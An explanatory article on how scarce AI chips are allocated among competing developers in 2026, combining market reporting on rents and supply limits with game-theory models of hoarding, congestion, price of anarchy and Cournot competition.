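# Allocating Scarce AI Chips Among Competing Developers: Efficiency Losses and Payments That Could Correct Them

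## What does it mean for AI developers to compete for scarce chips?

AI accelerators are chips that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), where Nvidia is the leading designer, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers, the companies that train or serve AI models, need thousands of accelerators. They can buy them outright or rent them from companies that own data centres. The total stock grows slowly, so the more capacity one developer holds, the less is left for its rivals. Each developer decides how much to seek based on its own interest.

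When self-interested users draw on a limited resource, they may overcrowd it, leave part of it idle, or leave it with someone who uses it less productively than another would. Payments between users, or rules that settle access in advance, can sometimes recover the loss. Economists developed most of the theory on this problem for roads, fisheries and communication networks. It applies to chips by analogy, and the analogy fits some parts of the chip market better than others.

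### Why supply grows slowly

An accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit on new computing capacity was electric power for data centres. Chips became the tightest limit in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

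TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google accelerators, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100 percent, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Customers have already booked the entire output of one planned plant in Arizona, where construction has not begun.

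Memory supply is about as tight. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so more memory for AI means less for phones and laptops. CNAS cites analysts who expect the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Advanced packaging, the step that joins dies and memory, was the bottleneck in 2023. That constraint has since eased, though it reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

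Manufacturers' understandable caution about expanding has made the scarcity worse. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting something. Manufacturers expanded to meet demand that was partly fictitious, and lost money. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as spending on AI took off.

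A developer also can't easily switch suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410.

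### Who decides who gets chips

Some allocation happens before any developer bids. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. Nvidia then chooses which chips to make with the capacity it gets. In March 2026, with sales to China stalled, it switched production from the older H200 to its new Rubin generation, for which American firms had confirmed orders. Nvidia also influences who rents its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the rule.

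Most other chips reach developers through cloud providers. These include the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others) and the "neoclouds", younger companies whose business is buying accelerators and leasing them out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, by a research firm that also brokers rentals, divides the market by length of contract:

- Contracts of four to five years go mostly to large AI developers, in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts and more. That is about 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs of Nvidia's GB300 type.
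- Contracts from three months to about three years serve smaller developers and other firms, along with large developers topping up. One-year rents respond fastest when the market tightens.
- Short rentals include on-demand and spot capacity. On-demand providers post a fixed hourly price and seldom change it, so a surge in demand shows up first as a lack of anything to rent.

Some chip owners also build models, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which runs the Grok chatbot. These companies do not use a market price to allocate chips internally. A Wall Street Journal story from October, carried by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, describes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overriding the formal process to move capacity to projects he favoured. Meta debated whether to let Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have some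 of its chips, and decided against it for the time being. Other owners do rent to rivals. An owner deciding whether to do so has to weigh the rent against what the chips would earn in its own products and what the rival would do with them.

### The market in 2026

Rents for AI chips rose steeply in the spring. The price of a one-year contract for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's index. Spot prices for the newer Blackwell generation rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, published in April.

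Even so, price alone did not determine who got chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and buyers had already taken all the capacity due to come online until August or September. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers instead of one-year contracts. Developers in turn rationed their own customers. Anthropic adjusted its session limits, GitHub capped use of its Copilot coding assistant, and OpenAI announced the end of its Sora video app, partly to free chips for other products. Claude's programming interface was up 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, compared with the usual 99.99 percent among established cloud providers.

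Rents rose unevenly. In May the spot price of an H200 fell from $7 to about $4 an hour within three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. But by late October rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the Blackwell B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Cloud providers often asked for as much as 30 percent of a multiyear contract upfront. On November 17 Nvidia told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

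That same week, on November 16, the US government announced a licensing rule for overseas data centres that rent substantial capacity to Chinese customers. The rule took effect three days later. Thousands of Blackwell B300s meant for those customers became available to others, as Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes. The price of an hour on a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

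On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a summary in the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, *AI算力市場變天？*, one executive at a company that runs models for customers said multiyear rents on some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. The summary also says that another executive had just signed three-to-five-year leases at up to 20 percent below October's average, and that 59 percent of those at a trading event for GPU contracts were sellers and 23 percent were buyers. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers suspected some developers had committed to more than they could use.

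It is hard to say how far rents fell, since most deals are private. The 30 to 40 percent figure rests on one unnamed executive. SemiAnalysis measured a 10 percent drop in November for contracts on B300s and GB300s, as IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports. In reply, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for blocks below about 5,000 GPUs and rising significantly for large, well-networked ones. Musk has capacity to sell, so his claim about large blocks deserves some caution. His claim about smaller blocks fits SpaceX's own pricing. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports that the company cut its rate for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Yet Musk was also asking to rent GB300s for Grok, provided they were already running. And in India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts still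 faced increases of 50 to 70 percent at the start of December, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

Prices most likely fell moderately and unevenly from a very high level. The B300's price of $7.19 was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

Chips can be scarce even when there is no shortage. A shortage exists when buyers want more at the going price than sellers offer, as in March. Scarcity is broader. It exists whenever giving a chip-hour to one developer deprives another of a use it would have paid for. A fall in rents can end a shortage without ending scarcity, which disappears only when the rent falls to roughly the cost of keeping the chip running. Chips are also not interchangeable. A developer that needs 20,000 GPUs on a fast network today cannot use 64 that become free next month instead, so some servers can go unsold while buyers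 are desperate for others. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, drawing on the news site TechCrunch, suggests that the brokers in November may have been seeing this kind of distribution problem more than a problem of demand, because rental indexes held fairly steady. However, those indexes rely mostly on data from neoclouds, and hyperscalers dominate the market.

### A game with two developers

Game theory describes choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Hindustan Times story, some companies hedge against the shortage by contracting for more capacity than they need. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between ordering what they need and ordering extra. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars a month after rent, with A's payoff first.

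| | B orders what it needs | B orders extra |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders what it needs** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A orders extra** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If developers A and B both order only what they need, each earns 10. If A alone orders extra, it can cope with any surge in demand and earns 12, while B faces higher rents and a smaller supply of chips and earns 5. If both order extra, each pays more for chips, some of which sit idle, and earns 7.

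A *unilateral deviation* is a change of choice by one developer while the other keeps its own. If both order what they need, A can go from 10 to 12 by ordering extra, so that cell is unstable. If both order extra, a developer that cuts its order alone drops from 7 to 5, so neither does. A set of choices from which nobody gains by a unilateral deviation is a *Nash equilibrium*. This game has only one, in the bottom right corner, although both developers would prefer the top left, where each orders what it needs. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

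The loss comes from an *externality*, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others and that the chooser does not bear or receive. When A first deviates, A gains 2 and B loses 5, but A considers only its own gain. The *price of anarchy* measures how much total value such decisions can lose. It is the best achievable total value divided by the total value at the worst equilibrium, so 1 means no loss. (When the totals are costs, the ratio is inverted.) Here the best total is 20 and the equilibrium total is 14, so the price of anarchy is 20/14, or about 1.43.

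That figure counts only the two developers. Their *joint payoff* is the sum of their payoffs. *Total welfare* also includes the gains and losses of users, chip owners and anyone else affected, so it can give a very different answer. Suppose the chip owner earns 10 when both developers order what they need, 12 when one orders extra and 14 when both do, and users gain 10 in every case. Total welfare is then 40 in the top left cell, 39 when one developer orders extra and 38 at the equilibrium. The price of anarchy falls to 40/38, or about 1.05. Most of what the developers lost went to the chip owner as rent, and only 2 was wasted on chips that did nothing.

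The developers' joint payoff and total welfare can also move in opposite directions. Suppose A and B agree to rent fewer chips, serve fewer customers and charge them more. Their joint payoff rises to 24, the chip owner's income falls to 7 and the users' gain falls to 3. The joint payoff is then higher than in any cell of the table, but total welfare is 34, lower than in any cell. A payment scheme that raises the joint payoff therefore may not benefit anyone else, and if it works by restricting output, it probably does harm.

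### What an ordinary price would do

These problems would need no special remedy in an ideal market, where very many developers rent identical chip-hours at one public price and each is too small to affect it. Each developer rents more until another hour would earn less than the rent. Since all pay the same rent, the last hour is worth the same to each of them, and moving a chip from one developer to another cannot raise the total value. The hoarding game would not arise either, because A's order would be too small to change what B pays or can get.

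The actual market is far from this. A developer that signs for 48,000 GPUs knows that its demand affects the rental price, so it has a reason to rent fewer, or to secure supply before a rival does. The concentration index values that Akimitsu computes for the cloud layer (1,410) and for use of leading AI models (about 1,150) correspond to about seven and nine equal firms. Antitrust agencies find that tolerable, but the argument for the competitive price assumes that firms ignore their own effect on it, and seven or nine large firms will not. The market also has no single public price. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* points out that rental deals are bilateral and mostly unpublished, and that no active derivatives market provides a price signal.

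When several developers share a pool of chips, each job can slow down everyone else's. Rent often doesn't account for this delay, since developers who pay a flat hourly rate aren't charged for making others wait.

Competition for customers distorts developers' bids for chips. The Decoder reports that the founder of the software company Retool switched from Anthropic to OpenAI during the spring outages because Anthropic's service kept failing, despite preferring Anthropic's model. Part of what OpenAI's chips earned from such a switch was revenue that Anthropic lost. A developer will pay as readily for revenue taken from a rival as for new value, so the highest bidder for a chip may not be the one that would create the most value with it.

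Higher phone prices are a real burden on buyers, but memory makers gain what those buyers lose, and such shifts happen all the time in a well-working market. Harm that reaches people without passing through any price is different. Examples are smoke from a generator beside a data centre and the damage done by a model that its developer released in a hurry. The rent on the chips doesn't reflect such harm, so a developer that considers only its rent will use too many of them.

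## Why do developers overuse chips that they share?

Developers who share a *pool* of chips, such as a cloud provider's fleet, have a reason to submit too many jobs, because rent often doesn't account for the delay each job causes others. Game theorists study this problem with *congestion games*, in which each player chooses resources and each resource becomes slower or more expensive as more players choose it.

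### What congestion means on a pool of chips

The most familiar effect of crowding is a queue. A training run that needs 500 GPUs has to wait until 500 are free. Services that answer users' requests tend to slow down instead, because each chip handles more requests at once. On spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, crowding also interrupts jobs, and an interrupted training run loses any work done since it last saved its progress.

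*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) distinguishes *soft congestion*, a delay that rises steadily with load (such as a chatbot slowing down), from *hard congestion*, a capacity limit that nobody can exceed (such as a full cluster). The paper's main application is air traffic, but it also lists cloud servers as an application.

The resource in the game can also be a time slot. *COAST* (2026), a system that recommends start times for jobs on high-performance computers, treats each job as a player and its start time as the player's choice. Two jobs interfere with each other only if their running times overlap.

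Users cut back when a shared pool gets slow, but only in response to their own delays. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) models a GPU cloud with many tenants, each of whom submits less work as the price or the queueing delay rises. In the model, tenants with tight deadlines respond more strongly to delay, and tenants with no deadline ignore it. A tenant running an overnight data-processing job can therefore keep adding work to a queue that is badly slowing someone else's chatbot.

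The theory has two versions. An *atomic* game has finitely many players, each of whom adds a noticeable load. A *non-atomic* game has a very large number of players, each too small to affect anything alone. Developers that run thousands of GPUs are atomic players, while people typing questions into a chatbot are close to non-atomic.

### Why an equilibrium exists and why it can be a bad one

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every atomic congestion game with players of equal size has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. The proof uses a *potential function*, a single number attached to each arrangement of the players. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, write it as

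Φ = Σₑ [ ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … + ℓₑ(xₑ) ],

where xₑ is the number of players on resource e and ℓₑ(j) is the delay there when j players use it. For each resource, the sum starts with the delay for a lone user, adds the delay with two users, and continues up to the current number.

Mansour, Pochter and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Learning Theory*, give a short argument that a Nash equilibrium exists. Suppose one player moves from resource e to resource f. Its own delay changes from ℓₑ(xₑ) to ℓ_f(x_f + 1). Φ loses its last term for e and gains one new term for f, so it changes by exactly the same amount as the player's delay. Every move that helps the mover therefore lowers Φ. Since there are only finitely many arrangements, Φ must eventually stop falling, and at that point no player can gain by moving alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

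This argument leaves out the delay that the mover causes to others. A small version of an example that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920 shows what goes wrong. Ten jobs choose between two pools. Every job on the slow pool waits 10 minutes, however many jobs are there. Each job on the fast pool waits one minute for every job there, including itself.

| Jobs on the fast pool | Wait for each of them (minutes) | Potential Φ | Total wait of all ten jobs (minutes) |
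|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 9 | 9 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

Jobs keep moving to the fast pool until nine or ten are on it, because that is where the potential is lowest. But the total wait is lowest when only five jobs are there. A sixth job that moves over cuts its own wait from 10 minutes to 6 but adds a minute to the wait of each of the five jobs already there, so the total wait rises by one minute. If all ten jobs end up on the fast pool, the total wait is the same as if that pool did not exist.

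Crowding can still occur when users have different preferences. In an example from Su and colleagues, users choose between two destinations and differ in how much they value each. In equilibrium, 8.5 of the 9 units of traffic go to one destination, although 7 would be best. Moving to the best split would lower total delay from 307 to 286.

The guarantee of an equilibrium also requires players of equal size, but AI developers vary widely in size. Mansour and colleagues describe a game with two players, one twice the size of the other, in which one of them always wants to switch routes, whatever the two choose. An equilibrium does exist if the resources are identical machines and each job picks one, but Su and colleagues show that hard capacity limits can eliminate it again. Developers of very different sizes sharing a real pool might therefore keep moving their jobs without ever settling.

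### The shared pool

So far the number of jobs has been fixed, and the only choice has been where to run them. But developers also choose how much to run. Suppose A and B share one pool and have already paid a flat fee for access. They choose loads x₁ and x₂, and each unit of load is worth 12 − (x₁ + x₂), in millions of dollars a month. A unit would be worth 12 if nobody had to wait, but each unit run by either developer slows the pool enough to reduce the value of every unit by 1.

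A's payoff is x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂). A little more load raises that payoff at a rate of 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, so A keeps adding load until the rate reaches zero, at

x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2.

B does the same with the roles swapped. Both conditions hold only when each developer's load is 4. The pool then carries 8 units worth 4 each, so each developer earns 16 and their joint payoff is 32.

Now suppose they chose the total load X together. Their joint payoff would be X(12 − X), which is highest at X = 6. With 3 units each, every unit is worth 6 and each developer earns 18, for a joint payoff of 36, so both are better off with less load. Kameda and Altman (2008), in *Inefficient Noncooperation in Networking Games of Common-Pool Resources*, describe a general class of network systems in which selfish users reach an equilibrium even though another outcome would be better for everyone.

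The developers don't stay at 3 units each because neither pays the whole *congestion cost*, the value that its load takes from everyone on the pool. At that point, extra load earns A money at a rate of 3 per unit. Each extra unit also lowers the value of each of B's 3 units by 1, so B loses money at the same rate and the pair gains nothing. A considers only its own payoff, so it expands. If B stays at 3, A does best at 4.5, which raises A's payoff from 18 to 20.25 and cuts B's from 18 to 13.5. A toll equal to the cost imposed on the other developer would correct this. If one developer simply held back, the other would have an incentive to expand.

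The formula in *COAST* includes the same overlooked effect on other users. When a job of size r joins a time slot with load L, the system counts the added congestion as (L + r)² − L², which equals r(L + r) + rL. If every unit waits in proportion to the total load, r(L + r) is the job's own delay and rL is the delay it causes others. A self-interested user would count only r(L + r). COAST can count both because a central platform computes the recommended start times.

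The shared pool has a potential function too, and comparing it with the joint payoff shows exactly what the equilibrium gets wrong:

- potential: 12(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂
- joint payoff: 12(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − 2x₁x₂

The term x₁x₂ is the delay that each developer causes the other. The joint payoff subtracts it twice, once for each developer, but the potential subtracts it only once. When both developers move from 3 to 4, the potential rises from 45 to 48, while the joint payoff falls from 36 to 32.

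### More developers on the same pool

With n identical developers, each one's condition becomes 12 − X − xᵢ = 0, where xᵢ is its own load and X is the total. Each therefore runs 12/(n + 1) units. The total load is 12n/(n + 1), each unit is worth 12/(n + 1), and the joint payoff is 144n/(n + 1)². The best joint payoff is still 36, however many developers share it. Dividing gives the price of anarchy:

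36 ÷ [144n/(n + 1)²] = (n + 1)²/(4n).

The 12 cancels out, and any other starting value or rate of decline would too, as long as the value of a unit falls linearly.

| Developers | Total load | Joint payoff | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 3.025 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 25.5 |

A developer with the chips to itself bears all the delay it causes, so it chooses the best load, but one of ten equal developers bears only a tenth of the delay it causes. The loss grows without limit as developers are added, since the ratio is close to n/4 for large n. Newcomers also keep arriving, because a unit of load is always worth something, however crowded the pool. Similarly, one of López's (2005) two conditions for a "tragedy of the commons" among hosts on a computer network is that one more host can always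 gain by behaving selfishly.

Akimitsu's concentration index for the use of leading AI models corresponds to about nine equal firms. Nine equal developers sharing one such pool would have a price of anarchy of 2.78. That number is only an illustration, because leading developers don't all share one pool and real delay doesn't rise in a straight line.

Whether developers are overusing the chips also depends on why the value of a unit falls as total use rises. The same algebra describes *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose quantities and the market price falls as total output rises. In that case, customers gain more than the firms lose, because they pay less and buy more. In the shared pool, the loss is time spent waiting, which benefits nobody. If extra load mainly made AI services cheaper, the developers' joint payoff would fall in the same way, but they would not be overusing the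 chips.

### The standard bounds, and why they don't apply here

The best-known results on congestion games limit how bad an equilibrium can be when delay rises linearly with load. In Pigou's example, many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. Everyone takes the second road, and the average trip lasts an hour. Splitting the drivers evenly would cut the average to three quarters of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) states that no network with linear delays and such small users has a price of anarchy above 4/3.

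Koutsoupias and Christodoulou showed in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that the limit is 5/2 for users of finite size. It is higher because a user deciding whether to move has to count the delay its own arrival would add, and this can keep everyone in a bad arrangement. For example, suppose three developers share three clusters and three storage systems, and the delay on each cluster or storage system equals the number of developers using it. Each developer can use either its own cluster and storage system, or the other two clusters and the next developer's storage system. If all three choose the first option, each has a delay of 1 + 1 = 2. If all three choose the second, every cluster has two users and every storage system has one, so each developer has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. No developer gains by switching back alone, because it would be the third user of its own cluster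 and the second user of its own storage system, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5. The total delay is therefore 15 when it could be 6.

Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that both limits are tight, meaning that some games reach them. Users who are lucky or well coordinated can do better than 5/2. Christodoulou and colleagues report that in an atomic game with straight-line delays, the average delay at the best equilibrium is never more than about 1.577 times the optimum. The 5/2 limit applies to average delay. For the delay of the worst-off player, Koutsoupias and Christodoulou find that the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of players when players have different options.

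None of these limits covers the shared pool, where the price of anarchy passes 5/2 at eight developers and keeps rising as more join. The limits assume that the total amount of traffic is fixed, so efficiency can be lost only through users' choices of where to go. The shared pool loses efficiency because developers run too much. If their total use were fixed, the price of anarchy would be 1, since there is only one place to run a job.

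The bounds are also ratios of total delay, whereas the shared-pool figure is a ratio of net value, meaning the value of the work minus the delay. With a hundred developers, the work would be worth about 142.6 without any waiting, and delay reduces that by 141.2. The ratio is huge because so little value remains, even though delay is only about four times the 36 it would be at the optimum.

Even for jobs that have to run somewhere, 4/3 is probably too optimistic for a busy pool, because queues grow much faster than linearly as a pool fills up. The formula that Christodoulou and colleagues give for the standard bound yields about 3.5 when users are tiny and delays rise with the tenth power of load. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the price of anarchy has no limit, even with just two roads, if there is no restriction on how delay rises.

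### Crowding when each developer's chips are fixed

Many developers have a fixed number of chips, at least for now, so they can't increase their total load, but they can still crowd into the same uses. In *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026) study players who divide fixed resources among several projects. Their model fits a developer that divides its GPUs among, say, a coding assistant, a video generator and a search tool, though the paper is not about chips.

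A player that puts x units into project i receives aᵢx/(bᵢ + Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is all players' total investment in the project, aᵢ is the size of the prize, and bᵢ is a baseline load, such as capacity already committed by firms outside the game. When one player invests more, it reduces every other player's share. The model assumes that each player uses all of its resources, that every player faces the same aᵢ and bᵢ, and that all players choose once, without randomness.

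The game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, each player earns the same return on the last unit in every project it uses, and could earn no more in a project it doesn't use. If the projects are ranked by aᵢ/bᵢ, the return on the first unit anyone invests, each player uses those from the top of the list down to some cutoff. Players with more resources go at least as far down the list as those with fewer, because a large player drives down its own returns in the best projects, which makes mediocre ones more attractive to it. Larger players also put at least as much into every project.

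One of the paper's examples has five projects, with prizes of 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2 and a baseline of 1 each, and four players with 15, 14, 3 and 1 units. The two largest players use all five projects, the third uses the top four and the smallest uses the top three. Their payoffs total 27.88. Sonin and colleagues also give a formula for the division of units that maximises the total payoff, which here is 28.12. The players put 28.6 of their 33 units into the top three projects, when about 25.1 would be best, but their total payoff is less than 1 percent below the maximum.

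Crowding can be harmful even when resources are fixed. Suppose many small players have 10 units between them. One project has a prize of 10 and a baseline of 0.1, so a single unit is enough to collect most of the prize. The other has a prize of 1,000 and a baseline of 1,000, so each unit there earns about 1. The players put 9.9 units into the first project, where they mostly take shares from one another, and earn 10 in total across both projects. The best division puts about 0.9 units in the first project and earns 18, so the price of anarchy is 1.8. The first project resembles a small, lucrative market that every developer rushes into at once.

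Sonin and colleagues do not establish how large the loss can be in general. They leave sharp bounds on the price of anarchy for later work, along with bounds that account for how resources are spread among the players. They also warn that the cutoff pattern may not hold if players earn different returns from the same project, as seems likely for AI developers with different models and customers.

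Developers may also fail to reach the equilibrium by taking turns improving their own positions, although players in Rosenthal's games always reach one this way. In an example with two players who hold 70 units and 1 unit, the small player keeps moving its unit back and forth between two projects, and the large one keeps shifting about 8 units in response. Almost every starting point leads to this cycle.

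### Where the overuse result holds

The shared-pool result holds only if access is open and users don't pay for the delays they cause. Flat fees create both conditions. *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second*, a paper on pricing network capacity, points out that users who have paid a flat fee benefit individually from extra use but share the benefits of restraint with everyone else. Congestion then drives away the users who value the service most. Chatbot subscriptions also charge flat fees, which is one reason a developer might impose session limits, as Anthropic did in the spring.

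Hourly rent weakens the result, even though providers don't set it to control delay. If A and B each paid 3 per unit of load on the shared pool, each would choose 3 units, which is the best load. If they paid 6 per unit, each would choose 2, and the pool would produce 32 before rent. That is the same output as with no charge, but this time because they use the pool too little. Rents in 2026 are high, so rented pools may not be overused. The case for overuse is stronger for fleets that a company's teams share without paying.

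A fixed reservation can eliminate this overuse. Suppose A and B split the pool and each uses only its own half. With half as many chips, each unit of a developer's load causes twice the delay, but only to that developer, so a unit is worth 12 − 2xᵢ. Each chooses 3 units and earns 18, for a joint payoff of 36. Large developers that lease whole clusters for four or five years are in roughly this position, so congestion between them should be modest.

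The split works this well only while both developers need chips equally. In a month when B has nothing to run, A could run 6 units on the whole pool and earn 36. If A is confined to its half, it still runs 3 units and earns 18, and the other half sits idle.

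## Why can chips stay with a developer who makes less of them?

When two developers split a pool of chips and keep to their own halves, neither slows the other down, but the split also fixes which chips each developer holds. If one developer gets twice as much work out of each chip as the other, half the chips stay with the less productive developer. The size of this loss depends on how the developers use the chips, and they mostly use them to sell competing AI services.

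### Cournot competition

In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot described two owners of separate springs who each decide how much water to sell, with the market price depending on the total. According to *Network Cournot Competition* (Abolhassani, Bateni and colleagues, 2014), Cournot found a single equilibrium when demand is linear and both sellers have the same costs. In that equilibrium, the price is above the cost of supplying another unit.

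A seller who adds a unit earns the price of that unit but lowers the price of everything it already sells, so it stops expanding while buyers would still pay more than the extra unit costs. It ignores the harm the lower price does to its rival, which by itself would lead it to sell too much, but it also ignores the larger benefit to buyers, so overall it sells too little.

The numbers from the shared pool illustrate the difference. Suppose the price of an AI service is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each of two developers then sells 4 units, for the same reason that each put a load of 4 on the pool. Users gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, which here is half the square of total output.

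| Total output or load | Developers' joint payoff | Users' gain in a product market | Total welfare in a product market | Total value of a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| 8 (equilibrium) | 32 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

An agreement to cut the total from 8 to 6 raises the developers' joint payoff by 4, both on the pool and in the product market. The cut adds 4 to total value on the pool, because waiting benefits nobody, but it reduces total welfare in the product market by 10, because it raises the price users pay. Real AI services combine both effects, since extra use of a fleet can slow responses and lower prices.

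Abolhassani and colleagues prove that Cournot competition with linear prices, like congestion games, has a potential function, even when firms sell in several markets at once. With nonlinear prices, no such function exists.

### What a chip limit changes

A developer cannot sell more than its chips can produce, so it runs every chip if it wants to sell more than that and leaves some idle if it wants to sell less. In *Competition for Scarce Resources*, Eső, Nocke and White (2007) study firms that have the same technology but may hold different amounts of capacity. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Eső and colleagues prove that every division of capacity leads to exactly one Cournot equilibrium, in which the firms with the least capacity use all of it and any firms with spare capacity all produce the same amount.

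A market with chip limits can lose value in several ways:

- Total output can be too low because developers limit what they sell to support the price. This can happen without a single idle chip if they order too few chips in the first place.
- Chips can sit idle because their holder would lose more from a lower price than it would earn from the extra sales.
- Chips can run all day for a developer that makes less with them than a rival would.

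Utilisation figures would reveal only the second of these.

### The six chips

Developers 1 and 2 hold three chips each. Developer 1 makes 2 units of service per chip and developer 2 makes 1, perhaps because developer 1 has better software for running its models. Production costs nothing once a developer has the chips. The price is A minus total output, so A measures how strong demand is.

In an example with A = 30, developer 1 makes 6 units at full capacity and developer 2 makes 3. A little more output would raise developer 1's revenue at a rate of 30 − 2×6 − 3 = 15 per unit, and developer 2's at a rate of 30 − 6 − 2×3 = 18. Both rates are positive, so neither developer would gain by making less. Total output is 9, the price is 21, and revenues are 126 and 63. Users gain 40.5, which brings total welfare to 229.5.

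Now move chips from developer 2 to developer 1, one at a time.

| Chips moved | Total output | Price | Revenue of developer 1 | Revenue of developer 2 | Users' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | 126 | 63 | 40.5 | 229.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | 11 | 19 | 190 | 19 | 60.5 | 269.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 216 | 0 | 72 | 288 |

The original division loses 58.5, about a fifth of the attainable welfare, even though every chip is running. Moving all the chips would recover that loss, with 27 going to the developers and 31.5 to users. But developer 2 has no reason to give up even one chip without payment, because its revenue would fall from 63 to 40. This doesn't settle whether developer 1 could pay enough to persuade it.

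The answer changes when demand is weaker, with A = 12. Developer 2 still runs all its chips, but developer 1 now does best by selling (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5 units, which leaves three quarters of a chip idle. Total welfare is about 61.9, compared with 67.5 if every chip ran. If developer 1 held all six chips, it would be a monopolist able to make 12 units, but it would sell only 6. The joint payoff would rise from 33.75 to 36, while total welfare would fall to 54.

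If developer 1 has all the chips, it sells A/2 units, up to its limit of 12. This exceeds the original output of 9 only if A is above 18. Giving chips to the more productive developer therefore helps users when chips are scarce relative to demand, but mainly removes a competitor when they are plentiful.

Economists have found similar effects in markets without capacity limits. Lahiri and Ono (1988) show in *Helping Minor Firms Reduces Welfare* that welfare can fall when an inefficient firm gains market share, because it takes production away from firms with lower costs. Suppose the price is again 12 minus total output, one firm has no production costs, and the other pays 5 per unit. The first firm sells about 5.67 units and the second about 0.67, and total welfare is 52.6. If the higher-cost firm closed, the other would sell 6 units and total welfare would rise to 54, even though users would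 pay a higher price.

### When rivals also compete for the chips

In the six-chip example, the chips start out misallocated and stay that way. Eső and colleagues model identical rival firms that can compete for capacity before selling their products. Each firm's cost of making another unit rises with its output. Capacity is divided among the firms in the way that maximizes their joint profit, as it would be in an efficient auction or in bargaining without obstacles.

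When capacity is scarce, all firms get equal shares and use them fully. Once capacity passes a threshold, one firm buys far more than the rest and leaves some of that capacity unused. Its purchases keep the smaller firms from expanding. Because it sells the most, it loses the most when the price falls, so it has good reason not to use it all. This pattern holds for any number of firms.

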